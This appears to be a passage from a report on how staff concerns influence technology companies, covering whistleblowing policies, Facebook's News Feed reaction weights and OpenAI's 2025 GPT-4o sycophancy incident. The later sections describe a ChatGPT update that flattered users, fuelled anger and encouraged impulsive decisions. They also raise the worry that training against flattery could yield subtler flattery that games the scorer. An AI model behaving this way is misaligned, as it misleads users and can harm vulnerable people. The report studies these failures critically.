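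Damage to a career is also hard to prove. Ethics workers interviewed in earlier research said that their companies judged people on launches, so delaying one could hurt their prospects. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes demotion and reduced responsibilities, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An employee who misses a promotion after delaying a launch would have to show that they were passed over for raising the concern. The manager could reply that the employee had completed too few projects, and both could sincerely believe their own account.

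AIWI warns that reporting a concern inside the company, which may look safer than going to a regulator, can increase the risk of retaliation. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure does not show which route is more dangerous. If 95% of people who raise concerns do so internally and both routes carry the same risk, about 95% of retaliation cases will involve internal reports. The research does show that people who report internally can still face retaliation.

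Employees who leave no longer have to fear missing a promotion, but they lose most opportunities to influence the design. They cannot attend a launch meeting, inspect a new training run or comment on an unredacted Risk Report. They may also have fewer formal ways to report concerns. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that this is true of their former employees, whereas Anthropic said it placed no limits on former employees. Someone who resigns over a model can still describe its problems in public, subject to confidentiality, but has to rely on others to change it.

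### Outside scores

The *AI Safety Index* is the most recent outside rating of these arrangements. It covers nine companies and uses evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Its "Governance & Accountability" grade is based on four indicators. One covers the company's structure and mandate, and the other three cover whistleblowing, specifically the transparency of the company's policy, the quality of that policy, and the company's reporting culture and past conduct. Seven experts reviewed the evidence, and the index averages their grades.

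| Company | Governance and accountability grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- |
| Meta | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- |
| xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

These grades cover more than speaking up. Each expert could decide how to weight the indicators, so Anthropic's B may partly reflect its unusual corporate structure. The company survey also rewards disclosure, so a company that publishes little can score badly even if its managers listen well. The index is most useful where the panel compared a policy with conduct, as it did for Meta, whose policy alone would have left a more favourable impression.

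In 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The median score for risk governance, which includes decision-making, audits and risk culture, was 20%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so most companies could improve considerably by copying their competitors.

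Across the 12 companies the researchers assessed, the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. An employee who raises a concern at such a company may find nobody senior whose main job is to question a launch. The researchers assessed written commitments, which they acknowledge may differ from what a company does. Some frameworks have changed since, including Anthropic's, so the scores describe 2025 better than the present.

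Neither assessment reports whether staff know about their channels or use them. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies. If so, even a well-designed channel will receive few concerns.

### The nuclear regulator's process

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a more demanding way to handle internal dissent. Under its Differing Professional Opinions process, an employee who disagrees with the agency on a technical matter, such as the safety of a power plant, can have a three-person panel review the case. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that panel members should have relevant expertise and ideally come from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can remain anonymous by having a surrogate represent them, and can appeal the decision.

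Hastings-Woodhouse uses the term "resolution mechanism" for a process that tries to settle a disagreement. A reporting mechanism mainly ensures that leaders hear dissenting opinions, and does little to oblige them to respond. OpenAI's process for safety concerns lies between the two. The compliance team reviews each concern with experts, but the policy provides no independent panel or appeal, and reviewers mainly check whether the right people are making the decision.

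An AI company would find it difficult to copy the nuclear process. The commission regulates power plants that other organisations run, so it doesn't lose sales if a panel agrees with the dissenter. It also has clearer standards. A reactor design, for example, must show an expected frequency of large-scale core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years. A panel asked whether a chatbot is too agreeable would first have to decide how agreeable it should be. The panel would also need to work quickly, because companies update their models often.

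The commission's process has weaknesses. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that fear of retaliation has often kept government employees from using dissent channels, and that retaliation has occasionally occurred even though most agencies forbid it. Outsiders also cannot learn from the procedure how often a panel has sided with the employee, or how often the agency then changed a decision. The process is a good model of a fair hearing, but without those figures it is weak evidence that fair hearings make technology safer.

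Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes letting any member of the technical staff on a hypothetical government AI project halt a training run immediately. Longer pauses would need approval from progressively more senior people. She compares this to the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota production line stop it. Employees who use OpenAI's channel for safety concerns or Anthropic's for noncompliance can't halt a run that way and have to persuade someone else to act.

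A commenter on *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, who appears to work for the company, argued that publishing a policy matters little compared with whether the company upholds it. A document can show that staff have a way to raise concerns and who is supposed to respond, but not whether raising a concern changes a model. SB 53 requires large developers to tell their directors, but not the public, about the reports they receive. From 2027, California's Attorney General must produce yearly anonymised figures on the reports employees make to the state. These will show how many people spoke up, but not what happened to the systems they were worried about.

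## Leaked documents on Facebook's ranking system

Internal records can show what happened after an employee raised a concern, but companies rarely publish them. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed a large set of the company's documents. She had worked on the Civic Integrity team, one of the groups responsible for the quality and trustworthiness of content. Her lawyers gave redacted copies to Congress, and a group of 17 news organisations obtained them.

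Some of the documents concern the machine-learning system that ranked posts in Facebook's News Feed. Employees argued for about three years over which kinds of user behaviour it should favour. This is probably the best-documented early case of staff disputing the objective of a machine-learning system already in use.

### How a feed ranks posts

Each time a user refreshed the feed, the software scored every available post. It predicted how likely the user was to like the post, comment on it or respond in some other way, multiplied each likelihood by a weight, and added up the results. The highest-scoring posts went to the top. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that the software could use more than 10,000 signals to make its predictions. Facebook chose the weights, based on how much it decided each kind of response was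 worth.

In this invented example, the software compares two posts for one user:

| Response | Weight | Friend's photo | Political article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% chance: 0.30 | 10% chance: 0.10 |
| Angry reaction | 5 | 0% chance: 0 | 8% chance: 0.40 |
| Comment | 30 | 1% chance: 0.30 | 1% chance: 0.30 |
| Total score | | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The article ranks first because the user is fairly likely to react angrily to it. If Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to 4, the article would score 0.72 and stay on top. At a weight of 1.5, it would score 0.52 and rank below the photo. The order switches at a weight of 2.5, where both posts score 0.60.

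Engineers can change a weight like this directly, but a reward signal, such as the one OpenAI based on ChatGPT users' feedback, affects a model only through training.

Facebook also lowered the scores of posts that its software judged to be harmful, but this safeguard could fail when a post's score was very high. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Halving a score that high still left the post at the top of the feed, so better detection of harmful posts could not fully make up for a badly designed formula.

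### The weight of an angry reaction

In 2016 Facebook let users respond to a post with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" as well as a like. The next year it began to count each of these reactions as five likes. The company wanted to reverse a decline in posting and conversation, and reasoned that choosing a reaction took more effort than a like and showed stronger feeling. One employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that this was possible.

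| When | Value of an angry reaction, in likes | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | Same as "angry" |
| 2018 | 4 | Same as "angry" |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | Same as "angry" |
| September or early October 2020 | 0 | "Love" rises to 2 |

The 2018 cut applied equally to all emotional reactions. In 2019, data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content. That July, staff began circulating a proposal to lower the value of several reactions to one like or zero. A later version kept "love" and "sad" at four likes because they seemed safer. One employee argued that changing the weights would be easier than trying to identify toxic comments automatically.

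At the last minute, Facebook dropped the plan to apply the measures worldwide. A staff member later explained that "the voice of caution won out", because the company did not want to treat some emotions as worth more than others. This was a reasonable worry. During the wider debate, an employee had pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

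Further research found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. In 2020, Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5 likes, and then removed the angry reaction from the calculation. Merrill and Oremus date the removal to September 2020. Metz's CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal post of 15 September that planned the change for around 1 October, so Facebook may have announced it in September and made it in October.

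After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. Users were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus conclude that Facebook had not faced a trade-off between reducing such content and keeping users active, but they do not give the size of the improvements. Facebook also changed other parts of the formula at around the same time, such as no longer counting single-character comments, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the change to the angry reaction alone.

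The Post's headline also drew criticism. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the article focused on anger even though all five new reactions had the same weight. Reason (2021) pointed out that users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, about one twenty-fifth as often.

The critics are right that Facebook did not single out anger for promotion. But weekly totals don't show how the weight affected misinformation, because angry reactions were concentrated on particular kinds of posts. A false article that attracted many angry reactions would still gain an advantage over an accurate one that attracted only likes. The fall in misinformation after the change is better evidence of the weight's effect.

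An independent Pew Research Center study of posts by members of the US Congress from 2016 and 2017 also linked the angry reaction to conflict, finding that confrontational posts were more likely to draw it. The study does not show that the ranking made politicians more confrontational, since they may have had more to argue about after the 2016 election.

### The "meaningful social interactions" objective

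In January 2018 Facebook made the reaction weights part of a new objective called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the feed would favour exchanges with friends and family over videos and articles from professional publishers. Research had suggested that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) also describe a commercial motive in their Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

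A like was worth one point, a reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a substantial comment was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

According to Metz, Facebook built the first version in just over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and ran experiments to see whether extra likes or comments led people to post more. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the research seemed limited because the document did not mention asking users about the content of their posts or comments. The points depended on who was interacting and how, so a long, angry comment could earn as many as a kind one.

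MSI slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Staff began raising warnings within the year. In surveys in summer 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. That November, a researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true for 13 other popular publishers and websites. The researcher wrote that the financial incentives created by Facebook's algorithms did not appear to be "aligned with our mission".

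In April 2019, two researchers reported complaints from European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. The party had an obvious reason to blame Facebook for its own negative campaigning, but Facebook's researchers had heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

### Proposals that Facebook accepted and refused

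In the same month, a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Staff later focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score in a user's feed if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would share it or comment on it.

Early tests showed that reducing downstream MSI for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend it to other content. According to her April 2020 memo, he was willing to test the idea but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

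The narrower change left gaps because Facebook's software for recognising civic content missed much of it in many countries at risk of violence, as staff noted in *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal document. They planned a one-month test, with a control group, in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States. One part of the test removed downstream meaningful social interactions (MSI) from all content. The staff intended the measures for crises, and planned to track MSI and the number of visits as well as misinformation.

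Facebook adjusted MSI more quickly when it threatened the number of users. In April 2018, staff found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. By the end of September, the company had identified 11 countries where it used a mixture of MSI and recommended video. This took about five months, whereas the angry reaction kept some weight for about three years. The comparison is rough because a fall in daily users is easier to measure than harm from misinformation, but it suggests that the company's leaders found some kinds of evidence more persuasive than others.

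### Facebook's reply

Facebook defended itself to its employees in *Our Position on Polarization and Elections* shortly before Haugen appeared on the television programme *60 Minutes*. The company argued that a change to one site's ranking could not explain divisions across society, because polarisation in the United States had begun to rise decades before social media and had fallen in some countries where social media use was high. It also wrote that research on well-being had driven the 2018 change and that it had refined the formula since.

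This is a fair answer to the charge that Facebook was the main cause of political division. In most of the internal warnings, staff made a narrower claim, that the formula rewarded outrage and helped misinformation spread. According to the memo, hate speech made up only about 0.05% of what people saw, but this figure doesn't measure misinformation or lawful posts written to provoke anger.

Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, came closer to addressing the staff's complaint. He said that people will exploit any system that optimises for something, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and reduce such problems. The documents partly support him. They show that the team found the problems, but that executives sometimes refused its solutions.

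### How much of the change staff caused

There is good evidence that staff influenced the weight of the angry reaction. Their criticism came before the change, and Facebook eventually did what researchers had proposed in 2019. The reason given in the internal post of September 2020 was to make MSI "capture more useful interactions", which is consistent with the research. The researchers who collected evidence in 2019 and 2020 have a better claim to credit than the employee who gave the first warning, because Merrill and Oremus do not connect that warning to the later studies.

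Facebook also considered its reputation. For a July 2020 proposal, staff consulted "Comms", apparently the communications department, on whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend publicly. That may explain the choice between 0 and 0.5, but not the much larger drop from 5. The approaching presidential election and other pressures could have affected the timing. The ranking team had also concluded in early 2019 that MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits, so Facebook may have felt it had less to lose than before by changing the formula.

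The evidence that staff influenced the change to civic and health content is similarly good, since employees identified the fault and tested the remedy before Facebook adopted it. The pandemic may have made managers more willing to act on health misinformation.

Another change, in August 2021, is harder to credit to staff. Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts, about 16 months after Zuckerberg had refused to extend a similar measure. By then, users had told the company in surveys that they wanted less politics, and critics had blamed it for how protesters used the site before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Staff had probably made the change easier by developing and testing similar ideas, but outside pressure may well have been decisive.

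### What leaked documents add and leave out

Ethics staff at other companies told interviewers that they often did not see how product teams made their final decisions. Haugen's documents include proposals, test results and reasons for refusal, many with dates. They also show that Facebook accepted a concern about the angry reaction and changed its weight. Few outsiders could have noticed the change, because Facebook did not publish its weights and had told Mashable in 2017 that reactions counted only "a little more than likes".

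The documents are detailed, but their account of Zuckerberg's reasons comes from one memo by Stepanov, and Zuckerberg might have described the meeting differently. Lawyers also removed most employees' names, which makes it hard to tell whether several warnings came from different people or how senior those people were.

Haugen's choice of documents probably affects the impression the collection gives. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, put it at more than 1,300 documents, a small part of what a company of Facebook's size produces. As a member of an integrity team, Haugen was likely to come across and copy research on harm. The collection may lack the arguments of people who weighed the downsides of a change. According to one internal Facebook document, for example, public policy staff usually reviewed significant changes to the ranking, so a decision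 could depend on discussions outside the research teams.

In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin introduced 37 documents on ranking that the technology site Gizmodo released in May 2022. They left out two parts of a series on MSI because these contained sensitive information. Researchers can now examine more of the material in Harvard's FBarchive, which, according to The Journalist's Resource, has made over 800 documents available since October 2023.

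Journalists can also reach different conclusions by relying on different documents. Hagey and Horwitz cite tests from August 2018 in which people spent less time on Facebook after the MSI change. Metz cites a research note from November 2019, according to which they spent more time looking at their News Feeds. The two documents may have measured different things, but someone who read only one of the articles could easily misjudge how the change had affected the company.

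### The ranking system after 2021

Facebook continued to reduce the prominence of political content after the leak. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes a series of changes that gave less prominence to news and to posts about elections and social issues. These changes went well beyond what Facebook's researchers had proposed. They also created a different risk, because exposure to news tends to increase people's knowledge and correct false beliefs.

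Demotions reduce the scores of posts that Facebook's software judges to be harmful. In January 2025, Joel Kaplan, an executive at Facebook's parent company, Meta, wrote that the company was getting rid of most demotions for content that its systems only predicted might break the rules. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reported that Meta had already eliminated demotions for misinformation.

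Demotions are separate from reaction weights, so Meta could have removed the demotions without restoring any weight to the angry reaction. A spokesperson confirmed in October 2021 that the angry reaction still had a weight of zero. No later confirmation is known, so it is unclear whether that was still true in 2026.

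## The 2025 GPT-4o update, in which expert testers were overruled

The OpenAI staff who tried out an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 had only an impression that something was wrong, and the figures suggested otherwise. Facebook's data scientists, by contrast, eventually had figures linking angry reactions to misinformation. The GPT-4o update flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI released it, then withdrew it within days.

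There are two detailed accounts of the decision. The first is a postmortem that OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, a week after the release. The second is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published that November, which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

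Staff had criticised the testing of GPT-4o before. In July 2024, two months after the model's release, three unnamed employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests to meet the launch date. One said that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, as Ayag recounted for the news site Rappler. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", though she accepted that the process had been stressful for staff. The Post also reported that OpenAI had arranged for evaluators to be ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Both sides may be right, since a company can spend heavily on tests and still leave too little time for them.

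Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 make a more serious allegation, that OpenAI released the original GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. This account comes from the Japanese incident log 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), which cites an Associated Press report. OpenAI said it was reviewing the complaints. If the allegation is true, staff had raised the problem about a year before the update that made it widely known.

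### The version called HH

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the April update. He had previously worked at the consumer technology companies Dropbox and Instacart. In early 2023, OpenAI hired a measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Turley recalled that this was controversial among colleagues, who were used to judging their work by how impressive the research was. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of the product's success.

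Engineers made many versions of the update, each trained slightly differently, and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, in which users preferred the answers of a version that staff called HH. Four employees said that people who had HH were also more likely to return to ChatGPT daily.

HH also had to go through an expert spot check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the reporters that HH had seemed off because it was too eager to keep a conversation going and praised users in exaggerated language.

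OpenAI's automated tests had missed this because none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one much earlier. OpenAI had also already stated in its Model Spec that its models should not be sycophantic.

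The company therefore had to decide whether a few experts' dislike of the update was enough reason to hold it back when it had good test scores and users were happy with it. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call". Neither account names who made the decision. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technology officials, lists the approval process and the person responsible among the questions OpenAI had left unanswered.

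OpenAI's postmortem gives no figures on how often the testers had disliked earlier updates that turned out well, so it is hard to judge how unreasonable the decision was at the time. A vague objection should have worried managers a good deal if the testers seldom objected, but it would have been little evidence of a problem if they objected to most updates.

### How clearly the testers warned the company

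According to OpenAI, nobody "explicitly flagged" sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

The two accounts could both be true if testers discussed sycophancy among themselves but put a milder comment in their formal feedback. OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Both sides have a motive to slant their accounts, since OpenAI might face lawsuits and would look better if the warning was vague, while a precise warning would reflect well on the employees who were overruled. The Slack messages and the testers' notes are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how specific the warning was.

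Either the clearest form of the concern, which used the word "sycophancy", stayed in the Slack channel and reached no one with authority, or the decision-makers saw it and rejected it. OpenAI's account suggests that they rejected at least the milder version, because it describes managers weighing the testers' impressions against the numbers before approving the launch.

The testers' wording may have mattered. A tester who reported sycophancy could have cited the Model Spec, but one who said that HH "felt" off was giving an opinion about style, and the company had favourable data from real users to weigh against it. The decision fits the preference for numbers that Widder found in technology teams, even though the company employed these specialists for their judgement.

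### How users' approval can reward flattery

On the Monday after the release, the teams that work on ChatGPT met in San Francisco to find out what had gone wrong. They concluded that training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation published before the postmortem, likewise blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

The postmortem added that the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means the answer was bad, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

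As an invented example, suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model produces a candid reply and a flattering one. The candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.4 on user feedback. The flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. Each reply's total score is an average of its two scores, weighted by how much the developers want each signal to count.

| Weight on user feedback | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Reply that training favours |
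|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 | Candid |
| 15% | 0.74 | 0.65 | Candid |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 | Flattering |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 | Flattering |

When feedback has a weight of 10%, the candid reply's total is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.76. Raising that weight lowers the candid reply's total and raises the flattering reply's. The totals are equal at a weight of about 29%. Above that, training makes flattery more likely, even if nobody wants a flattering model and the replies themselves stay the same.

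The example also illustrates how OpenAI could miss the problem by testing changes one at a time. The update combined new ways of using feedback with changes to memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial separately. If two changes each have the effect of adding 15 percentage points to the weight on feedback, the candid reply still scores higher after either one, but with both, the effective weight is 30% and the flattering reply scores higher.

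OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. The system prompt may also have been a cause. Georgetown Law cites a post by Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, saying that the update launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects on behaviour.

### What the A/B test could not detect

HH's flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, so the people in the A/B test must have encountered it, and on the whole they liked the model. After the release, ChatGPT's most vocal users complained immediately. One of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

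The A/B test may have measured users' average preference correctly despite these reactions. People who complain on social media are not a representative sample, and most users may have still liked HH. Flattery that is pleasant in a single answer may also become irritating after a day. If the test was accurate, OpenAI's mistake was to treat users' preference as evidence that the update was good for them.

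A small test is also poor at detecting harm that affects few people. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is 560,000 of 800 million weekly users, but a trial of 10,000 users would include only about seven. If a new version doubled the number to 14, the company could not easily distinguish the increase from chance.

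A larger trial, with about 34,000 people on each version, would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting that doubling at the usual threshold for statistical significance. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI could have run a trial of this size. But it would also have had to look for signs of distress, and at the time its investigators searched conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for self-harm or psychological distress.

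OpenAI measured the 0.07% figure after replacing GPT-4o, so the share could have been different before. The figure also includes only people who showed signs of a crisis. Mental health professionals told the Times that the group at risk was probably much larger, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. In a trial of 10,000, that would be 500 to 1,500 people.

An A/B test that measures how often users come back can make harm look like success, because it counts someone who spends hours a day discussing a delusion with ChatGPT as a loyal user. OpenAI's safety researchers had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a study of how ChatGPT affected people's emotional well-being. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.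 This does not prove that heavy use is harmful, since lonely people may use a chatbot more.

### The return to an earlier flattering version

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began rolling back to GG, a version from late March.

OpenAI described GG's answers as "more balanced", but GG also flattered users too much. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back to a version before GG because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

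The company had also received warnings about ChatGPT's behaviour before HH existed. In March, Altman and other leaders received many emails from users who believed the chatbot understood them better than any person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked several senior colleagues to investigate.

The quick rollback left in place much of what had worried the testers, and GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model for more than three months afterwards. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The withdrawn update, HH, was in general use for less than a week, so it probably accounts for few of these cases. The reporters could not establish how many would have become ill anyway.

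The testers' doubts contributed little to the rollback. OpenAI had heard them and launched the update anyway, then changed its mind after two days of monitoring users' reactions and internal data. The doubts had more influence on what the company promised afterwards. OpenAI wrote that the testers had been "hinting at something important" and that it should give such testing more weight in future.

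### Retraining the model against sycophancy

In its May postmortem, OpenAI promised to build sycophancy tests into the release process. Work on these tests had begun before the GPT-4o update, and the failed launch made the work urgent. In June, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told colleagues what his team was doing to make ChatGPT safer for vulnerable people. Employees contacted him afterwards to offer help, and some described the experiences of relatives or friends.

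Besides adding a test, OpenAI changed its training. The *GPT-5 System Card*, published with the model on 7 August 2025, explains that the company scored the model's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, so training could now penalise flattery directly. The company noted that changing a system prompt is easier but has a more limited effect.

In a sycophancy test with a fixed set of messages, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and the GPT-5 version that reasons before it answers scored 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, the standard GPT-5 model gave 69% fewer sycophantic answers than GPT-4o to free users and 75% fewer to paying users. OpenAI was now using A/B tests to check for sycophancy, which it had overlooked in April, as well as to find out what people liked.

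These results are strong, but they come from the company and depend on its definition of sycophancy. Training a model on a score can also teach it to satisfy the scorer. In one post of his series *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged that sycophancy had improved but "still isn't great". Another post in the series welcomed the reduction in obvious flattery but warned that penalising it could eventually produce a subtler form that users would not notice.

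Outside researchers confirmed part of the improvement. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but could not reliably detect a harmful pattern that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI also found a significant improvement, though the model still responded poorly to users who felt addicted to chatbots.

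OpenAI's fixed-message test was not designed to find such gradual problems. Adam Raine, a California teenager, discussed suicide with ChatGPT for weeks before killing himself in April 2025. OpenAI later acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, cites a court filing in which his parents argued that the GPT-5 system card revealed inadequate testing for behaviour that could lead to such deaths.

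The Raine lawsuit cannot explain the new reward signal, because Raine's parents sued after GPT-5 came out. The public failure of HH is a more likely cause, along with the internal work already under way and reports from distressed users. Staff deserve some credit, since they had identified sycophancy as a problem and knew how to measure it. However, OpenAI prioritized their work only after HH's public failure, which the testers had tried to prevent.

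### New tests for distress and emotional reliance

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI also said that it was consulting clinicians and improving its tests for emotional dependency and distress. It released an update to the default model on 3 October. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, more than 170 mental health experts helped with the update, and the updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI had announced this work before the lawsuit, which may have sped it up.

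OpenAI created a test for emotional reliance at the same time. In May, the company had admitted that its research on this subject was not part of the release process, but five months later it was publishing test results. This is a fairly clear case of staff research becoming part of how the company assesses its models, although it is not publicly known who argued for the change.

OpenAI was still running these tests in 2026. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, and *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an update to ChatGPT's default models on 6 August, both cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The tests use a simulated user who reacts to the model's answers and tries to draw out unsafe ones over a long conversation. This addresses one weakness of the 2025 sycophancy test.

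The scores below are the share of the model's answers that complied with OpenAI's policies. The company deliberately made the conversations difficult, so the scores do not represent everyday use.

| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, first release | GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.984 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.981 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.987 | 0.965 | 0.989 | 0.961 |
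| Self-harm | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.967 | 0.901 |

The fall in the self-harm score between June and August was statistically significant. The share of answers that broke the policy tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released the model anyway, explaining that it had not seen more undesirable answers about self-harm when it tried the model with real users. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

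In both April 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI received a warning before a launch and gave more weight to results from real users. The later decision was easier to defend because the company had looked for harmful answers as well as approval, and the model still did better than the version released in May. But a limited trial can miss harmful answers that are rare in ordinary use, and OpenAI's promise to investigate the disagreement repeated one it had made three months earlier.

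Neither of these system cards gives a separate score for sycophancy in its safety section. A model can flatter a user's business plan without encouraging dependence or self-harm, so the newer tests don't fully replace the 2025 one. Without a comparable score, it is hard to tell whether the default models have kept GPT-5's improvement.

Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, describes two newer independent studies. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI reported that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of answers in long simulated conversations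 about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. The 99% figure is well above GPT-5.6 Sol's score in August, so it may come from another model or another test.

### Pressure to make ChatGPT friendlier

Some users disliked GPT-5 because it seemed cold. OpenAI had planned to withdraw GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, but users protested and within days persuaded Altman to keep it available to paying customers. Users' approval had also helped HH pass its A/B test.

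In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to the company's Slack told the Times that he said OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could again behave more like a friend.

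The target gave product teams a reason to prefer whatever brought people back, and HH had done well on that measure. No public document shows that the target led anyone to change a reward signal. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, in Fortune) does report, though, that OpenAI told users it had considered their fondness for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users' complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar suggest that OpenAI had overcorrected.

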